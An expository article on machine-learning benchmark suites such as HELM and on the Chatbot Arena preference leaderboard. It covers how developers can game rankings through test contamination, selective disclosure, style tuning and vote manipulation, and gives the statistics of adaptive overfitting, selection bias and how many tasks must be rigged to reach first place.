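# Benchmark suites and leaderboard gaming in machine-learning evaluation

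## Benchmark suites, preference leaderboards and the ways to game them

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. GSM8K, for instance, contains grade-school mathematics problems, and a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) scores a point each time its final number matches the answer key. MMLU scores answers to multiple-choice questions from standardised exams in the same way. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and customers and journalists compare them, which leads to rankings.

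When people care about a ranking, developers have a reason to climb it by any means, including ones that don't make the model more useful. Two common remedies are to test every model on many benchmarks at once and to replace the answer key with votes from large numbers of people. Whether these remedies make cheating harder depends a good deal on how each kind of ranking works.

### HELM, a suite of benchmarks

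A suite runs several benchmarks under one protocol and combines the results into one ranking. The standard academic example is HELM, from the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced it in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) because existing results were hard to compare. The average model had results on only 17.9% of the tasks they considered core, and some prominent models had no test in common. Developers who used the same test often ran it differently, and details of the prompt could change one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. The Stanford group ran 30 models on the same tasks with the same prompts, which raised coverage to 96.0%.

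HELM calls each component benchmark a scenario. The first version had 16 core scenarios and 26 that tested narrower matters such as reasoning, memorisation of copyrighted text and generation of disinformation. On the core scenarios, HELM measured up to seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness (whether typos and similar noise worsen its performance), fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Some metrics did not apply to some scenarios, so HELM covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations. The full evaluation took 4,939 runs.

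HELM took a lot of work to keep running. A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) cut it to ten scenarios. Two are the open-book and closed-book versions of a test made from Google search queries. The other eight cover questions about stories, elementary science, MMLU, competition mathematics, GSM8K, legal interpretation, medical licensing exams and translation into English. *HELM Lite* also dropped most of the seven metrics and reports one accuracy figure for each subject. It left out robustness and fairness because both had closely tracked accuracy in the larger version, and calibration because many newer commercial models no longer exposed the probabilities needed to compute it.

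Combining ten task scores into one ranking requires an aggregation rule. HELM Lite uses the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. For example, if a model in a table of eleven beats nine of its ten rivals at translation and five at law, its mean win rate over those two tasks is 70%. This rule avoids averaging quantities in different units, such as exact matches and translation scores. Its designers acknowledged a drawback, which is that a win rate cannot be interpreted on its own because it depends on which other models are in the table. Stanford's newer tables instead use the mean score, the plain average of task scores.

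Those newer tables include HELM Capabilities, which Stanford CRFM (2025) described as its leaderboard for general ability. Its scenarios are harder, and the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* list GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, among them. Other HELM tables cover Arabic, long documents, medicine and finance.

Volunteers have maintained HELM on a best-effort basis since 1 June 2026, under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The software and existing leaderboards, including HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities, remain available, but nobody will add new evaluations to them, so developers can no longer raise their models' rankings. HELM still matters because Stanford published its prompts and the models' answers in full, which lets outsiders study how attempts to game a benchmark suite affect its results.

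### Chatbot Arena, a ranking by votes

A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes on which of two models' answers they prefer. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in spring 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and learns the models' names only after voting. The platform chooses which two models appear. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of marks because it is difficult to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard,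 while anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. They had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) showed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for text conversations alone.

To get from votes to a ranking, Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor one strength score. If model *i* has strength β*ᵢ* and model *j* has strength β*ⱼ*, the chance that *i* beats *j* is the logistic function of the difference:

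$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and the stronger model's chance rises towards 100% as the gap widens. The strengths can't be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that would make the actual votes most probable, giving extra weight to pairs that the platform rarely showed.

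Arena publishes the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. On that scale the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

where *R* is the published score. For a lead of 100 points the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. The stronger model should win 64% of its decided votes. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. One consequence is easy to miss. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the model predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, whatever voters do when they see A and C together. People's tastes need not line up so neatly, and a single score per model cannot show it when they don't.

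Arena has also made its formula more complex over time. In May 2026 it began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula so that the biases would not distort the models' scores.

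The table below shows how much separates the models at the top. It gives some rows from Arena's text ranking for 16–22 November 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 published them in its *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

| Rank | Model | Score | Error margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 | ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 | ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 | ±9 | 5,555 |
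| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 | ±6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 | ±6 | 18,286 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 | ±4 | 64,074 |

The leader is seven points ahead of the runner-up, and its own score has a margin of error of ten points. Under the formula, the leader should win about 51% of decided votes against the runner-up and about 54% against the model in tenth place. Fifth and tenth place are five points apart, which is worth less than one extra vote in a hundred. Because the scores are so close, gaining a few points through gaming could lift a model several places, yet would barely change its win rate against any one opponent.

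### Five routes up a ranking

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam marks track knowledge fairly well until schools depend on them. Teachers then drill for the exam, and marks rise faster than knowledge.

The law tends to blur the distinction between overfitting and gaming. Overfitting is a rise in a test score without an equal rise on new items of the same kind, and it can happen by accident. Gaming is deliberate action to raise a model's rank without an equal gain in what the ranking is meant to measure. A developer can do either without the other.

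The crudest way to game a benchmark is to train the model on the test items, so that it can recite the answers. This also happens by accident, because developers train on huge quantities of web text and many benchmarks are online with their answer keys. To outsiders, deliberate and accidental contamination look much the same. Liang and colleagues warned in the original HELM paper that they had only a limited understanding of how much contamination had affected the 30 models they ranked.

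A subtler practice is training on the test task, in which the developer uses none of the benchmark's items but trains the model on similar ones, such as thousands of exam questions in the same format. Scores then also rise on new questions of that kind, so this need not be overfitting as defined above. But the model's higher rank is misleading if the benchmark is meant to indicate general competence and the model has only become better at exams. People disagree about where legitimate preparation ends, because a developer who wants a model to be good at mathematics will naturally train it on mathematics problems.

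A developer can also raise a model's reported score without changing its training, by publishing only the best of several results. This is called selective disclosure. Every score is partly luck, so the highest of several is likely to be too high, an error statisticians call selection bias. On Chatbot Arena, developers can do this with private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model tested under an alias. The policy of LMArena (2025) allowed every developer to test several of them before a release, and the practice set off a public dispute that year. Selective disclosure is also possible on ordinary benchmarks. When Liang and colleagues released HELM Lite, some of their scores were lower than those the developers had reported. They could not establish why, because developers often did not disclose their exact prompts, but possible reasons included custom prompts and more elaborate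 ways of sampling answers. This does not prove that developers cherry-picked their results, but the freedom to choose prompts and sampling methods would allow them to.

The remaining two routes apply to rankings by vote. The first is tuning style to please voters. If people tend to prefer longer answers, or answers with headings and bullet points, a developer can train the model to write that way and collect votes without improving the content. Arena counters this with style control, a statistical correction that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting from the votes. But a clear layout sometimes does make an answer better, and voters may be right to reward it.

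The other way to game a preference leaderboard is to manipulate the votes: someone with a stake in the result votes for a favoured model or has software do so. The main obstacle is that the models' names are hidden. Voters can try to identify a model by asking who made it or by learning to recognise its style. Chatbot Arena filters out conversations in which the name of a model or company appears. LMArena also said it limited daily votes from each internet address and checked for automated traffic. Chiang and colleagues added a statistical test that compares each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags patterns that are unlikely to be due to chance. This test should be less likely to catch a manipulator who usually votes with the majority and departs from it only when the favoured model appears.

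### The case for breadth

Liang and colleagues at Stanford built a broad suite mainly because people put language models to many uses, and because an explicit list of what a suite covers also shows what it leaves out. A further claim is that a broad suite resists gaming, because averaging dilutes the gain from cheating on any one task. If a developer cheats on one task and gains 20 points there, the mean score rises by two points in a ten-task suite and by less than half a point in a 42-task suite. On this view, the easiest way to do well on the whole suite is to build a better model. A developer who wants a larger gain from gaming has to work on many tasks at once, and these may conflict, as when training for terse exam answers makes a model's summaries worse.

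The case for voting is that it tests models on new prompts. LMArena argued that most benchmarks are static and models train on most of what is on the internet, so they may have already seen the test questions. It said that a continuous stream of new prompts from real people avoids this contamination.

Both arguments are reasonable, but each has a weakness. Dilution works only if each task needs its own trick. If many tasks share a flaw, one trick can raise all their scores, and a two-point gain on every task raises the mean by two points however many tasks there are. HELM Lite may be an example. It marks answers automatically and is so strict about format that GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, ranked below the original because it followed the formatting instructions less well. A developer could gain a little on most of the scenarios just by training a model to answer in the expected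 form.

Developers can cheat on many tasks at once. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 139 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on the public test items of nine HELM Lite scenarios. It beat the leaderboard's best model on all nine but scored zero on the tenth, whose items it had not seen. This was a deliberate worst case, and the network was plainly not a capable model. Even so, adding public tasks did not prevent the cheating, which a single unseen task was enough to expose.

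Fresh prompts stop a model from memorising questions, but users' tastes stay much the same from week to week, and a developer can learn them. LMArena's policy allowed a company that tested an unreleased model to receive a sample of up to 20% of the votes, which could help it do so. Users also repeat some prompts, so the platform thins out the most frequent ones.

The value of breadth depends on quantities that can't be determined by argument alone, such as how much the weaknesses of different tasks overlap and how many points a model can gain by changing its style. Three kinds of evidence can help estimate them. Mathematical theory shows what must happen under stated assumptions about tests and developers, so its conclusions are only as relevant as those assumptions are realistic. In controlled experiments, researchers game a ranking on purpose and measure the effect. This establishes the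 cause, though often on a smaller scale than a commercial developer could manage. Observational studies of real tests and live leaderboards cover companies that benefit from ranking highly, but outsiders rarely know what a developer did, let alone why.

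## Theory of repeated testing and of averaging over many tasks

A benchmark score uses a sample of *n* items to estimate a model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all questions of the kind the test contains. The score can differ from the true accuracy by chance, but for one model and 10,000 items, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points with at least 95% probability. The error can be larger when developers score many models on the same items and use the results to decide what to try next.

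### How a test wears out

Suppose first that developers fix *k* submissions before anyone sees a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound for this case. The probability that at least one of the *k* scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The exponential part limits how far an average of *n* independent results can differ from its true value. The factor *k* is there because every submission is another chance for a large error. Solving for ε shows that the worst error among the *k* scores grows like the square root of (log *k*)/*n*. For 10,000 items and 100 submissions, this is about 0.02, or two percentage points. Because of the logarithm, further submissions add little error, and even 10,000 submissions raise the figure only to three points.

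In practice, developers usually look at a score, change the model and submit again, so each new model depends on the test items through the earlier scores. The bound above then fails, because it assumes that the choice of models did not depend on those items. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) derives a replacement by counting the possible models. A test with *n* items has *n* + 1 possible scores, and a developer may react differently to each one, so after *k* rounds there are up to (*n* + 1)*ᵏ* models that the developer could have submitted. Replacing *k* with that number in the first bound turns log *k* into *k* log(*n* + 1). Apart from the logarithm, the worst error can now grow like the square root of *k*/*n*. For 10,000 items and 100 submissions, that is ten percentage points, compared with two before. Both figures ignore constants, so they are a better guide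 to how fast the error grows than to its size.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that achieves this rate of growth without any real model. The test consists of yes-or-no questions whose answers are hidden. The attacker submits *k* lists of answers chosen by coin toss and keeps the lists that score above 50%. For each question, the final submission uses the most common answer among the kept lists.

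Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance, averaging about 50.4% on 10,000 questions. A majority vote adds up these advantages while much of the random error cancels out. With 100 lists the final submission should score about 52%, and with 10,000 lists about 71%. The two-point gain from 100 lists is far below the ten points in the rough calculation, which shows how much the constants matter. On new questions the submission would still score 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about them.

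Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final submission's public score improved as the number of lists grew, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed near 50%. Rounding the published scores is a weak defence, because the attack still works if rounding changes them by no more than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

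Serious developers don't submit coin tosses, but one who tries hundreds of small changes, keeps those that raised the score and combines them is doing something similar, perhaps in good faith. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that, in practice, heavily reused benchmarks have often stayed useful for longer than the worst case suggests.

### Publishing less: the Ladder and the reusable holdout

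The attack relies on small differences between scores, so the obvious remedy is to stop publishing them. Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder rule, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so a margin of one percentage point allows at most about a hundred new scores, however many models a competitor submits. Most coin-toss lists would produce no new score, so the attacker would have little to combine.

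The error of the Ladder is at most of the order of the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*. With 10,000 items, and again ignoring constants, this is 11 points for 100 submissions and 12 for 10,000. The guarantee is no better than the ten points for ordinary scoring at 100 submissions, but at 10,000 the figure for ordinary scoring is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, and the Ladder gives no estimate for the other submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the rate by adding randomness to the rule. No rule can do better than the square root of (log *k*)/*n*, which is the rate for submissions fixed in advance.

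Blum and Hardt experimented with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best earlier one. The attack gained no more against it than luck would explain. They also recomputed the rankings of a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions, using 1,785 submissions, and the rankings hardly changed. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, this is evidence that the Ladder does no harm to a ranking that is already reliable, but not that the contest needed it.

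Competitors can exploit the Ladder by opening more accounts. If the organiser tracks each account's best score separately, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015).

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a different remedy, the reusable holdout. It uses a training set that the developer can see and a hidden set, the holdout. For each submission, an algorithm compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, the developer gets back the training score and learns only that the two are close. If they disagree, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. The algorithm stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements. A developer can therefore check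 an enormous number of models that don't overfit, but only a limited number that do.

To test it, they generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and unrelated labels, so no method could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label on both the training data and 10,000 hidden data points, and combined 500 of them. With an ordinary holdout, the reported accuracy was more than 63%. The reusable holdout kept it within four points of the true accuracy.

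These remedies may also help explain why ordinary benchmarks last. Blum and Hardt point out that developers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers another explanation. Real models tend to get the same items wrong, so a thousand similar submissions are far less likely to include a lucky high score than a thousand lists of coin tosses.

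### The best of several equal variants

A developer can profit from luck without using any feedback. Suppose a developer has *N* variants of a model, all equally good, with true score μ. Each measured score is μ plus a random error with standard deviation *s*, the standard error. If the developer publishes only the highest score, its average value is

$$\mu + c(N)\,s$$

where *c*(*N*) is the average of the largest of *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The second term is the selection bias.

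For two variants, *c* can be worked out by hand. The larger of two numbers *a* and *b* equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. The sum averages zero. The difference *a* − *b* is normal with standard deviation √2, so the distance averages 2/√π, and *c* is half of that, 1/√π, or about 0.56. For more variants, the chance that all *N* draws fall below *x* is Φ(*x*)*ᴺ*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance for a single draw. Numerical integration then gives the average of the largest draw.

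| Variants tested (*N*) | *c*(*N*) | Excess if *s* is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |

Going from one variant to ten gains 1.54 standard errors, but going from ten to fifty adds only another 0.71. A gain of 7.7 points is still more than the gap between first and second place in the Arena ranking shown earlier, and this bias affects Arena scores whenever developers publish the best of several private variants. The practice is also unfair to a developer who abstains. If one developer tests a single variant, a rival tests ten, and all eleven are equally good and measured with equal precision, the first developer ranks first one time in eleven.

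The bias does not depend on scores following a bell curve, although the exact constants do. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best of two or more independent scores from the same distribution is too high on average whenever the scores vary at all. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse. When bidders estimate an item's value with random errors, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to developers who try many prompts or configurations on benchmark items and then report the best score.

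The bias is smaller when the variants differ in true quality or when their scores share some of the same error. If the variants differ in quality, luck has less influence on which one wins. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that such differences can never increase the bias, so it is largest when the variants are equally good. Error is shared when a developer scores all the variants on the same fixed items, because an unusually easy set raises every score without affecting which variant wins. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the formula's excess over the average variant falls by half. Preference leaderboards offer less of this protection because different people judge each variant on different prompts.

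### What averaging over tasks removes

The effect of averaging over more tasks depends on whether variants that score well on one task also tend to score well on the others. Suppose that a developer's variants have scores with standard deviation *s* on each of *m* tasks, and that the scores on any two tasks have correlation *r*. When *r* is 0, an unusually high score on one task does not help predict the scores on the others, and when *r* is 1, the scores on all tasks rise and fall together exactly.

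The variance of the sum of *m* scores is the sum of their *m* variances plus a covariance of *rs*² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the mean score:

$$\frac{ms^2 + m(m-1)rs^2}{m^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$$

The mean score therefore fluctuates by *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*). With ten tasks, this is 0.32*s* if *r* = 0. If *r* = 0.5, it is 0.74*s*, so averaging removes only about a quarter of the fluctuation. Adding more tasks hardly helps when *r* = 0.5. A suite of 42 scenarios, the size of the original HELM, would reduce the fluctuation to 0.72*s*, and no number of tasks could reduce it below *s*√*r*, or 0.71*s*.

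Selection bias shrinks by the same factor. If *s* is two points and a developer publishes the best of ten equally good variants, the published score on a single benchmark is 3.1 points too high on average. On a suite of ten unrelated tasks, the excess falls to 1.0 point. If *r* is 0.5 and the common fluctuation reflects nothing of value, the excess on the suite is still 2.3 points.

Which number applies depends on the source of the fluctuations. Luck in the choice of test items is independent from task to task, because each task has its own items, so averaging over tasks reduces it quickly. But a single benchmark with ten times as many items would reduce it just as much.

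A suite's advantage over a longer test is that when a trick works on one task, the other tasks dilute the gain. In a longer translation test, for example, a flaw would probably affect every item.

Averaging does not remove a weakness shared by many tasks, such as strict marking of answer format. In the formula, the gains from exploiting such a weakness appear as *r*, which remains when *m* becomes very large.

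A model that reasons better should improve on most tasks at once, which is what a suite is meant to detect. A shortcut that works across tasks produces the same statistical pattern, and the formula doesn't distinguish the two. A rise on all ten tasks is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it appears, unless the tasks differ enough that no shortcut would help on all of them. Adding ten more multiple-choice exams to a suite of multiple-choice exams does little to rule out such a shortcut.

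### What task scores give away

Suites usually publish a score for each task, which helps a user who cares more about law than translation. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that these per-task scores also help an attacker. The Ladder works because new records on a single ranking are rare. If users can weight the tasks as they like, there are many rankings, and a submission that sets no record on the overall mean may set one under another weighting. An organiser who reports all those records reveals much more about the hidden items.

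Allouah and Duchi calculated how many test items an organiser needs to keep the best scores accurate under every weighting of the tasks. For a fixed number of tasks, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions *k*. But it also grows exponentially with the number of tasks, until it reaches the order of √*k* when the number of tasks is a modest multiple of log *k*.

They then attacked saved results from four suites. Each submission was a router, a program that sends each question to one of two existing models according to a random rule. The attacker combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in the coin-toss attack. In one condition, the attacker saw a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. In the other, the attacker saw a router's overall mean only if it set a new record.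 The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner, a router that came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones.

| Suite | Task scores revealed | Only record means revealed |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

No final router came first on the fresh items in any trial. Hiding the task scores almost eliminated false winners on HELM Lite, but the attack still often succeeded on the other three benchmarks.

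The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an organiser would normally accept from one competitor. If the items are public, a developer can run that many tests privately, but could also train on the answers. The result therefore matters most for suites that keep their items hidden and let developers submit often. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem.

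### Aims and costs

All of this mathematics treats the developer as either an unlimited adversary or a source of random variants. The error bounds include the number of submissions and the number of items, but not the price of a submission or the value of first place. Real developers have aims and budgets. Someone who wants only a high rank will look for the trick that works on the most tasks, so *r* depends partly on what developers are trying to do. Someone who mainly wants a useful product may never look for such a trick. Coin-toss answers are free and a new prompt is cheap, but training another variant of a large model may be expensive enough that a developer tests three instead of fifty.

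## Theory of how many tasks must be rigged to reach first place

A developer who trains a model on one task's test items may get a perfect score on that task, but averaging over the suite dilutes the gain. Reaching first place may therefore require rigging several tasks. The number depends on the model's starting scores, its rivals and the aggregation rule. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates this number for four rules and reports that mean win rate usually requires rigging far more tasks than mean score does. But ranking by wins also has drawbacks, and Stanford stopped using mean win rate for its general-ability table in 2025.

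### Tasks as voters

Gordienko and colleagues borrow from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Each task is a voter, each model is a candidate, and a task's ballot is its ranking of the models by score. Training on a task's test items then amounts to what election theorists call shift bribery, in which a briber pays a voter to move one candidate up the ballot without changing the order of the others.

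A model's robustness number is the smallest number of tasks its developer must train on to put it in first place, alone or tied. The number is specific to a leaderboard and an aggregation rule, and it is zero for a model that already leads. A high number is good for the organiser because the developer must cheat on much of the suite.

The calculation assumes that the target model scores a perfect 1 on every rigged task and that all other scores stay the same.

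### The number under four rules

Take a suite of five tasks and three models.

| Model | Score on each of tasks 1–4 | Score on task 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Target | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Under mean score, the developer should start with the tasks that have the most room for improvement. Let *m* be the number of tasks, Δ the gap between the target's mean and the leader's, and *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on the possible gains, largest first. The robustness number is the smallest *k* for which

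$$G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_k \ge m\Delta$$

Here the gap is 0.20, so the target's total score must rise by 5 × 0.20 = 1.00. Rigging task 5 adds 0.80, which is not enough. Rigging any other task as well adds 0.30, for a total gain of 1.10. Rigging two tasks is therefore enough, and the target finishes with a mean of 0.82.

If the suite ranks models by their median score, the target must match A's median of 0.80. The median of five scores is the third highest, so the target needs at least 0.80 on three tasks. It has no such score yet, so its developer must rig three tasks.

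Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. A model prevails over a rival if it does at least as well on at least half of the tasks, and it comes first if it prevails over every rival. Model A beats the target on all five tasks, so the developer again has to rig three of them.

Under mean win rate, A starts at 100% because it beats both rivals on every task, B starts at 50%, and the target starts at 0%. On each rigged task the target beats both rivals, which raises its average over the five tasks by 20 percentage points. A now beats only B on that task, so A's average falls by 10 points and the gap between A and the target narrows by 30. After three rigged tasks, A still leads by 70% to 60%. After four, the target leads by 80% to 60%, so its robustness number is 4.

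Mean score is the easiest rule to exploit here because the target is very bad at task 5. Rigging that task gains 0.80, more than twice as much as rigging any other. Under the other three rules, rigging task 5 gains no more than rigging the neighbouring tasks.

Under the median or pairwise majority, coming first on half of the tasks is also enough to take first place overall, however far behind the model starts. Mean win rate has no such limit. In a table with many models, a strong leader beats almost every other model on almost every task, so its mean win rate is close to 100%, and a rival can catch up only by coming first on nearly every task.

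### Finding the cheapest set of tasks

For mean score and the median, a developer only has to sort or count. Mean win rate is harder, because the same set of rigged tasks must close the gap to every rival at once, and a task that helps against one rival may do little against another. Write *w* for a model's mean win rate before any rigging, and *q* for the amount by which rigging task *D* closes the gap to rival *A*. A set *S* of rigged tasks works if, for every rival *A*,

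$$\sum_{D \in S} q_D(A) \ge m\,(w_A - w_{\text{target}})$$

Gordienko and colleagues proved that finding the set of tasks that requires the least rigging to reach first place is NP-hard. No known method solves every instance of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

This offers very little protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and real leaderboards are small enough for ordinary optimisation software. Gordienko and colleagues found the exact minimum number of tasks for more than 4,500 models under all four rules in at most about two hours on a laptop. A developer doesn't need the exact minimum either, since a fast algorithm for the equivalent bribery problem finds a set at most one and a half times as large as the smallest, plus one task. A developer can also skip the calculation and train on every public task, much as Hasan and colleagues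 trained small models on HELM Lite's test items.

### Results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

Gordienko and colleagues computed the robustness number of every model on two leaderboards. The first came from Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which reports accuracy separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They treated each subject as a task and used the 22 models with complete results. The second used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. Its scores covered 4,507 models and came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked freely downloadable models.

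| Rule | MMLU: median number of tasks | BIG-Bench Hard: median number of tasks | MMLU: models needing five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: models needing five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

Under mean win rate, the developer of a typical model would have to rig more than three quarters of the tasks in MMLU and almost all of those in BIG-Bench Hard to reach first place. Under pairwise majority, the developer would have to rig 29 of MMLU's 57 tasks and 12 of BIG-Bench Hard's 24, the most that rule can require for suites of those sizes.

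The MMLU percentages in the fourth column represent three, two, one and one of 22 models, and each count includes the model that already leads. So under mean score, two challengers could reach first place by rigging five subjects, while none could under pairwise majority or mean win rate. These shares are very uncertain because there are so few models, and the 95% interval for mean score runs from 0% to 32%. The BIG-Bench Hard shares are tiny, but the table includes so many models that about 44 were within five tasks of first place under mean score and about 22 under mean win rate.

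Models already near the top may be a greater concern than typical ones, because their developers have more to gain from cheating and need to rig fewer tasks. For the quarter of BIG-Bench Hard models with the highest mean scores, the median number of rigged tasks needed to reach first place was 9 under mean score, 10 under the median, 12 under pairwise majority and 18 under mean win rate. For the top six models on MMLU, the corresponding medians were 6.5, 9.5, 18 and 21.

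Many of the 4,507 models are close relatives uploaded by the same account. When Gordienko and colleagues kept only the best model from each of 718 accounts, the medians barely changed. Reaching first place took at least as many rigged tasks under mean win rate as under mean score for all 22 MMLU models and for 4,492 of the 4,507 others, so the pattern is strong but not universal.

### How much depends on perfect scores

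How hard a rule is to rig can depend on the assumption that a rigged task scores 1. Suppose that training in the five-task example lifts a rigged score only to 0.81, just above A. Mean score then goes from the easiest of the four rules to rig to the hardest. Task 5 now gains 0.61 and each of the others 0.11, so four rigged tasks bring the target's mean to 0.788. That is still below A's mean, and the developer has to rig all five. Under mean win rate, four tasks still suffice, because 0.81 beats A just as 1 does.

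The same can happen with perfect scores if the leader is already close to the maximum. For a target that scores *t* on every task and a leader with mean score *L*, the share of tasks to rig is

$$\frac{L - t}{1 - t}$$

If the leader scores 0.80 and the target 0.60, half the tasks must be rigged; if they score 0.98 and 0.90, the share rises to four fifths. In a table with many models, roughly the same formula applies to mean win rate, with win rates in place of scores. Much of the difference between ranking by mean score and ranking by mean win rate therefore arises because leaders usually have win rates near 100% but scores well below it. The difference should be smaller on a suite that current models have nearly solved.

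Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test items may raise scores only partly and may make a model worse at other tasks, and they leave partial gains to future work. Both effects would raise the true robustness number above the calculated one. On MMLU, another effect probably lowers it, since all 57 subjects are multiple-choice exams and training on some may well improve the model's answers on the rest.

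The number of tasks also doesn't measure the expense of rigging them. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, and a developer who wants to rig as few questions as possible can favour the short subjects. Measured in questions, the developer of a typical model had to rig 16% of MMLU under mean score and 60% under mean win rate, compared with 28% and 78% when measured in subjects. Even the number of questions has little to do with expense, since adding another public test set to the training data costs almost nothing. The risk of getting caught does rise with the number of rigged tasks, because a row of perfect scores would attract attention.

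A high robustness number is most useful to an organiser who can keep some of the test items secret. Under mean win rate, the developer of a typical model on BIG-Bench Hard must rig 22 of the 24 tasks to reach first place. Hiding any three tasks would therefore prevent this, provided that training on the other 21 didn't improve the model's results on the hidden three. Under mean score, the organiser would have to hide twelve tasks to be sure.

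### The price of ranking by wins

The robustness number assumes a fixed list of models, but under mean win rate, the order of two models can depend on which others are in the table. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks.

| Number of tasks | Order of the original models | Order with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
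| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, newcomer, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, newcomer, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, newcomer |

At first X and Y tie, each winning 10 of its 18 comparisons, a mean win rate of 56%. The newcomer doesn't change the order of X, Y and Z on any task, but Y beats it on all nine tasks, while X beats it on only six. Y now has 19 wins out of 27 (70%) and X has 16 (59%), so Y is the sole leader, although X still beats Y on six of the nine tasks.

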